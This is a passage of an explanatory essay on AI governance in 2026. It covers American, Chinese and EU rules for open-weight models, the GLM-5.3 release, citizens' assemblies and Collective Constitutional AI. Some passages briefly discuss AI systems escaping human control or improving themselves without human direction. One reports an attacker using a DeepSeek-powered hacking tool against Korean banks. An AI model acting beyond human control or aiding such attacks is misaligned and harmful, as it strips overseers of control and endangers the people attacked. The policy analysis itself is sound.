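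观察者网 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a compromise, an independent AI regulator modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The regulator would give companies a large say in safety reviews, which might bring in more technical knowledge than an ordinary agency has. It would also let the biggest companies influence the rules for their smaller competitors, including developers of open models.

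### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Some American politicians are more worried about where open-weight models come from. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

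The committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), these companies used Chinese models for customer service, programming and taking inventory. The committees think a model could be harder to remove than a radio mast, because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss unusual behaviour in Chinese models.

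The committees' best evidence of harm comes from South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack was serious, but restricting American companies' use of Chinese models would not have prevented it. The case also doesn't show that downloadable weights were essential, because an attacker could use DeepSeek's hosted service instead.

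The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a Chinese developer can't monitor or switch off a model that a company runs on its own isolated computers. A company that had built many products around the model could still find it hard to replace. The report's recommendations include building American alternatives, finding out which models companies are running, and punishing developers that copy American models unlawfully.

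*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan, not yet adopted, to make companies like Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hope the publicity would discourage companies from using these models, without a ban that would anger the industry or Beijing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

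As of October, the United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Government purchasing bans, defences against distillation and support for American competitors served some of the same purposes. A full ban would set American users of open-weight models back by about three months and do little about foreign attackers. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere (Hall 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

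Congress is still debating how to treat open-weight models. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect access to these models, partly because they lower costs across many industries.

### What Xi Jinping said about openness

China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the observers who took this as a promise to keep publishing weights overlooked the rest of the speech. Xi next said that countries should be more aware of risks and keep AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness had also appeared in a Chinese government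 plan in 2017, before today's chatbots existed.

Open weights suit the Chinese government for several reasons. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights gets developers around the world to improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to run them. Government offices, banks and the army can use the models offline with secret data. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

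The Chinese government allows the release of open-weight models despite its concern with control. Webster thinks it has little fear of dissidents using the models, because Chinese internet platforms verify people's identities and monitor what they say. Attacks on Chinese computers seem more likely than dissidents' use of the models to change the government's mind. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights made little difference to China's security, since most people couldn't run the models on a threatening scale and the United States already had stronger ones. That argument gets weaker as smaller models improve.

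### China's proposals for tiered rules

China already has detailed rules for AI services that people use inside the country, including political censorship. It has no published law that requires a developer to pass a security review before releasing weights, but several experts want one. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court:

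| Technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files information with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Essential to national security | Normally no open release |

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, would go further and list the kinds of model that nobody may publish, including those whose weights could help someone make parts of a chemical or biological weapon or find flaws in computer systems.

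These proposals come from scholars, but officials are taking an interest. Cheung and Wang report that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiered rules to the public. The Ministry of Commerce had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

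Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, after those meetings. Either officials had not agreed on a limit or they did not think the model had reached it. Webster points out that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights at any time, with or without a new law. The lack of a formal rule therefore gives foreign users little assurance that the releases will continue.

### The EU's waiver for open-source models

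The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as GLM or Claude, which can do many tasks. Every developer that offers one in the EU must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of closed models must also write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build products on their models.

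The Act waives these documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, provided the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. A foreign developer of such a model also doesn't need a legal representative in the EU. The reasoning is that people can learn much of what they need by examining the model themselves.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, change and share it freely. A ban on commercial use, or a special condition for companies above a certain size, disqualifies it. Meta's Llama models would therefore probably fail, and so would Kimi K3, which large hosting companies can offer only under a separate agreement with Moonshot.

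### Systemic risk

The waiver ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act treats open and closed models alike at this level because being able to inspect a model doesn't make it less dangerous. Developers of both must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, though this protection means little once a developer has published the weights.

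A model falls into this group automatically if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, though the developer can argue that it doesn't belong there. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold because of its abilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Act's preamble says this notice is especially important for models that will be released as open source, because the rules are harder to enforce after release.

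These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so it is unclear how the Commission will use them against a foreign developer that has already published its weights.

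### California's SB 53

California also has a binding law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and makes no exception for open weights. Developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers don't need the state's permission to release a model.

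### How the rules apply to GLM-5.3

The American, Chinese and European rules apply to GLM-5.3 roughly as follows:

| Stage | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Reportedly exempt from voluntary testing | No published requirement for approval | Safety duties if it poses systemic risk |
| At release | Anyone may download it | Z.ai may publish it | Copyright policy and data summary, probably documentation too |
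| After release | Agencies can test it and refuse to buy it | Rules apply to hosted services | Fines, or an order to withdraw it |

The US Commerce Department has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can send to Z.ai, such as chips, but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. CAISI published its assessment more than three weeks after the weights came out. If an American company had built the same model and kept it closed, the August framework would probably have covered it because of its hacking ability, but publishing the weights would have made it exempt.

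Chinese law did not stop the release of GLM-5.3 either. Huang Li's proposed list would have, because the model can find software flaws, and Chen Bing's scheme would probably have required at least a security assessment.

GLM-5.3 probably doesn't qualify for the open-source waiver in the European rules, because its licence sets a special condition for the largest hosting companies. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash probably does, because it has the standard MIT licence. A hospital that fine-tuned either model would not normally take on the developer's duties, because the European Commission reserves those for changes that use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

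Whether GLM-5.3 automatically counts as a systemic risk is harder to tell. With about 40 billion active weights and six calculations per weight for each token, it would reach the EU's threshold after about 42 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so GLM-5.3 could be on either side of the line, especially since later reinforcement learning counts too. GLM-5.3 almost certainly didn't reach California's threshold, which would take about 420 trillion tokens. GLM-5.3 shows a weakness in judging models by computing power, because its late-stage training made it much more dangerous with fairly little extra computing.

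The Commission could still classify GLM-5.3 as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. It could then fine Z.ai for failing to reduce the risks and order it to stop offering the model in Europe. Z.ai could obey by closing its European service and removing its download page, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already made. A fine might make Z.ai more careful with later models if it wanted to keep its European customers.

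## How can the public have a say in powerful AI?

The public has had some influence on how AI models behave, but almost none on whether companies build or release them. AI companies have asked thousands of people what rules their chatbots should follow, and changed a few rules as a result. Citizens' assemblies have advised governments. None of these experiments gave ordinary people the power to stop a release. A government could also build AI that the public owns, but the best-known public model is far less capable than the leading models.

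Democratising the governance of AI is a different task from widening access to it, and it is hard for opposite reasons with closed and open-weight models. Suppose most people agreed that chatbots should never write political messages that exploit a particular reader's fears. OpenAI could apply this rule to every ChatGPT user tomorrow and drop it the day after, because it owns the model. Moonshot could train the same rule into Kimi, but anyone who downloaded the weights could train it out again. The public therefore needs some power over the owner of a closed model, while for an open-weight model it has to decide before the weights are released or make rules for everyone who uses them.

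### What people say they want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 US adults that the research centre AP-NORC ran in late September. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the usual argument against slowing down. But people had little faith in politicians to act on these priorities. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they could trust neither, more than chose either party.

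The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 57% had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, 42% in Swiss authorities and 10% in technology companies. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the survey may overrepresent people who already cared about AI.

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of what the public wants. If someone tells a pollster they want AI "under human control", a government can't tell from that answer whether they want Anthropic to keep its strongest model on its own servers or want a copy that Anthropic can't control.

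### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies also argued publicly about human control. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Axios, which published the story, reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some of society's decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

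Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted this. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*) and accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). But The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

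Amodei opposes letting AI govern people, but he thinks giving it more freedom to do particular jobs is clearly desirable in many cases. His examples, in an Axios story that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish.

The distinction is useful, but many small tasks can add up to a lot of power. Anthropic has said that Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September and speeding up work on the next model. Each piece of code is an ordinary task, but together they help shape the next model. If engineers can't check all the code properly, they still have the authority to reject it but much less real control. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he also said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop stronger systems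 by itself.

None of the leaders in the dispute publicly argued for AI to rule. The harder disagreement is over which humans should be in control, and "humans in charge" could just mean a company's executives. Amodei's phrase about democratic processes is a better answer, but it leaves unclear how those processes would affect a decision inside Anthropic.

### The Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office reports that on 30 November Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

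The G20 is a sensible place to seek international agreement on AI, because its members include the United States, China and the European Union, where nearly all the leading developers are based. But its declarations need every member's agreement and are not legally binding. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

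Open-weight models would be the hardest for a compact to cover. Once a model is public, whoever runs a copy controls it, and that person may be the one misusing it. If the compact only required that someone be able to switch an AI off, a ransomware gang could run GLM-5.3 and still comply, as long as the gang could switch it off. To give the public any control over such models, the compact would also have to cover the decision to publish them.

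### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tested whether the public could write a chatbot's rules. Anthropic trained Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for judging which of two answers is better. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write a different constitution (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

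Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, leaving 275.

To choose among these, a program sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree:

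Score = chance of agreement in group A × chance of agreement in group B

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. A statement supported by 99% of one group and 40% of the other would score only 0.40, even if the first group was so large that most participants agreed with the statement.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring stops one group from outvoting the other, but it protects only groups that the program can detect from their votes. Blind people, for example, might be spread across both groups and so have no special protection. The participants did, however, support a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution lacked.

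About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to understand. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

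Public input therefore barely reduced the model's ability and may have made it fairer. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also discarded the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no way to do so. Many AI agents can now send emails, so the public might want to reconsider that suggestion.

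The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited this research. But according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote the new constitution published in January 2026, with advice from Claude and a handful of outside experts.

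### OpenAI's grants and survey

In 2023, OpenAI also began funding ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

A later project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), did change some rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several difficult requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

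OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since participants judged individual answers and did not have to consider whether, for instance, a looser rule would allow political manipulation on a huge scale. But it did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they meant.

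### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to think. Organisers pick a varied group partly at random, let it question experts, and ask it for recommendations. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held one on how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents met over three weekends and received $500 each. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the number of residents at 40.

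Recommendations needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. Residents wanted humans to always make the final decision, staff to disclose when AI had helped answer an email, and a new board to oversee the county's systems. A proposal to use AI to help employees, but not to replace whole departments, got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 residents voted.

Some participants were annoyed to learn how many AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Others wanted to discuss data centres, but the organisers kept steering them back to matters the county controls. The council has promised to consider the recommendations and, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, is expected to explain which ones it will adopt and why.

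The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had a wider subject, AI's place in society. Its 40 members met for four days in November 2025 and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term research funding. They summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master", and asked for limits on what AI systems can decide by themselves. Ireland may hold a national assembly on AI, which a parliamentary committee has recommended (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

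Landemore wants to do this worldwide. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. Online discussions and national assemblies would then improve the resulting draft, and a global assembly would finish it. The first step is technically possible, since Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week. But chatbot users are not the whole public, and the models might distort their answers. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found some leading models were more secular or individualist than any of the 88 countries in a major survey of values.

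### Does consultation without power change anything?

A company can consult the public and still do what it had already planned. When Anthropic and OpenAI sought public input, they chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which to accept, and neither asked whether to release a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly criticises people who put their faith in deliberation for idealising citizens as calm reasoners and hoping for democracy without ordinary politics. Elections, strikes and lawsuits are more confrontational than an assembly, but they can force a company to do something it doesn't want to do.

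Landemore replies that a declaration can matter without a court to enforce it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it, although many countries still violate it. This is a fair point about slow change, but an open-weight release takes one afternoon, and nobody can reverse it once the norm gains influence.

A better reply is that an assembly could help rivals trust one another. Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but no company wants to slow down alone. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026), compares the companies to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to catch a hare.

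Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing ahead is worth 3, and slowing down while another company races is worth 0. A company should then slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance (3 ÷ 4) that all the others will too. If it has four rivals, each 90% likely to keep its promise independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 66% (0.9 to the power of 4). If each is 95% likely, the chance rises to 81%, so a little more trust would change the decision.

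Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators the companies engage can provide this trust, because the companies also set the risk limits. They want an independent citizens' assembly to act as a witness that every side can believe. But citizens can't inspect a model's weights themselves, so they would still depend on the evaluators. It is also unclear why Beijing or Washington would accept an assembly's word about a rival.

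An assembly would probably be most useful for setting the limits. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but less suited to diagnosing urgent technical problems. DeepSeek's internal committee currently chooses the company's "red lines" for publishing weights. An assembly could instead decide in advance what chance of helping a novice make a pathogen is too high, and experts could then test whether a new model exceeds it. This would avoid gathering 40 people for four days before every release.

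The limit would still need legal force. A legislature could require developers to respect it before publishing weights, and regulators could enforce it against closed models too. The law would bind only companies within the legislature's jurisdiction, so a Swiss assembly could stop a Swiss release but not a Chinese one.

Another option is to change who runs the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* describes a proposal by Isabelle Ferreras to give workers, shareholders and investors a significant role in corporate decisions. Staff might then be able to block a reckless release. But they would also be voting on decisions that affect their own jobs and shares, and most of the people a model affects don't work for its developer.

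### Publicly owned AI

A country can build its own model instead of asking a company to change one. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and code under a licence that allows almost any use. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and left out websites that had asked AI companies not to use their material.

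The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, this comes to about 4.4 million chip-hours, or $11 million at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The real cost was higher, because this estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the public supercomputer. It was still probably a small fraction of the cost of a leading model.

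Apertus was also much less capable. Its developers reported that the larger version averaged 67.5% on a group of standard language tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than a year old and had never been Meta's best model, averaged 67.3%. Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming, and had no equivalent of DeepSeek R1's step-by-step reasoning. It suits a Swiss office that wants to know exactly what its model was trained on, but it can't replace Claude or Kimi for difficult work.

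Governments can also share computing power and let researchers decide what to build. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which researchers can apply to use. By the same estimate, training a model like Apertus would occupy the whole machine for about five weeks. Training a model just large enough to fall under California's law, at 10²⁶ calculations, would occupy it for almost a year and a half. Each of the largest American data centres now being built costs roughly a hundred times as much as Isambard-AI.

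Public computing therefore helps outside researchers more than it helps the public control the most advanced AI. A university could use it to study a published model or test a safeguard without asking an AI company for permission. Several countries could pool their money to build a more powerful model, but they would then have to agree on who decides what it may do.

Public ownership alone doesn't guarantee the public a say in AI. Researchers made most of the choices about Apertus, and Swiss citizens can influence such choices only indirectly, through the government that funds the universities. And because Apertus is open-weight, a later vote to change its rules would apply only to new versions. That limit matters little for a model as weak as Apertus, but the developers of a public frontier model would have to decide whether to release its weights, just as private developers do.
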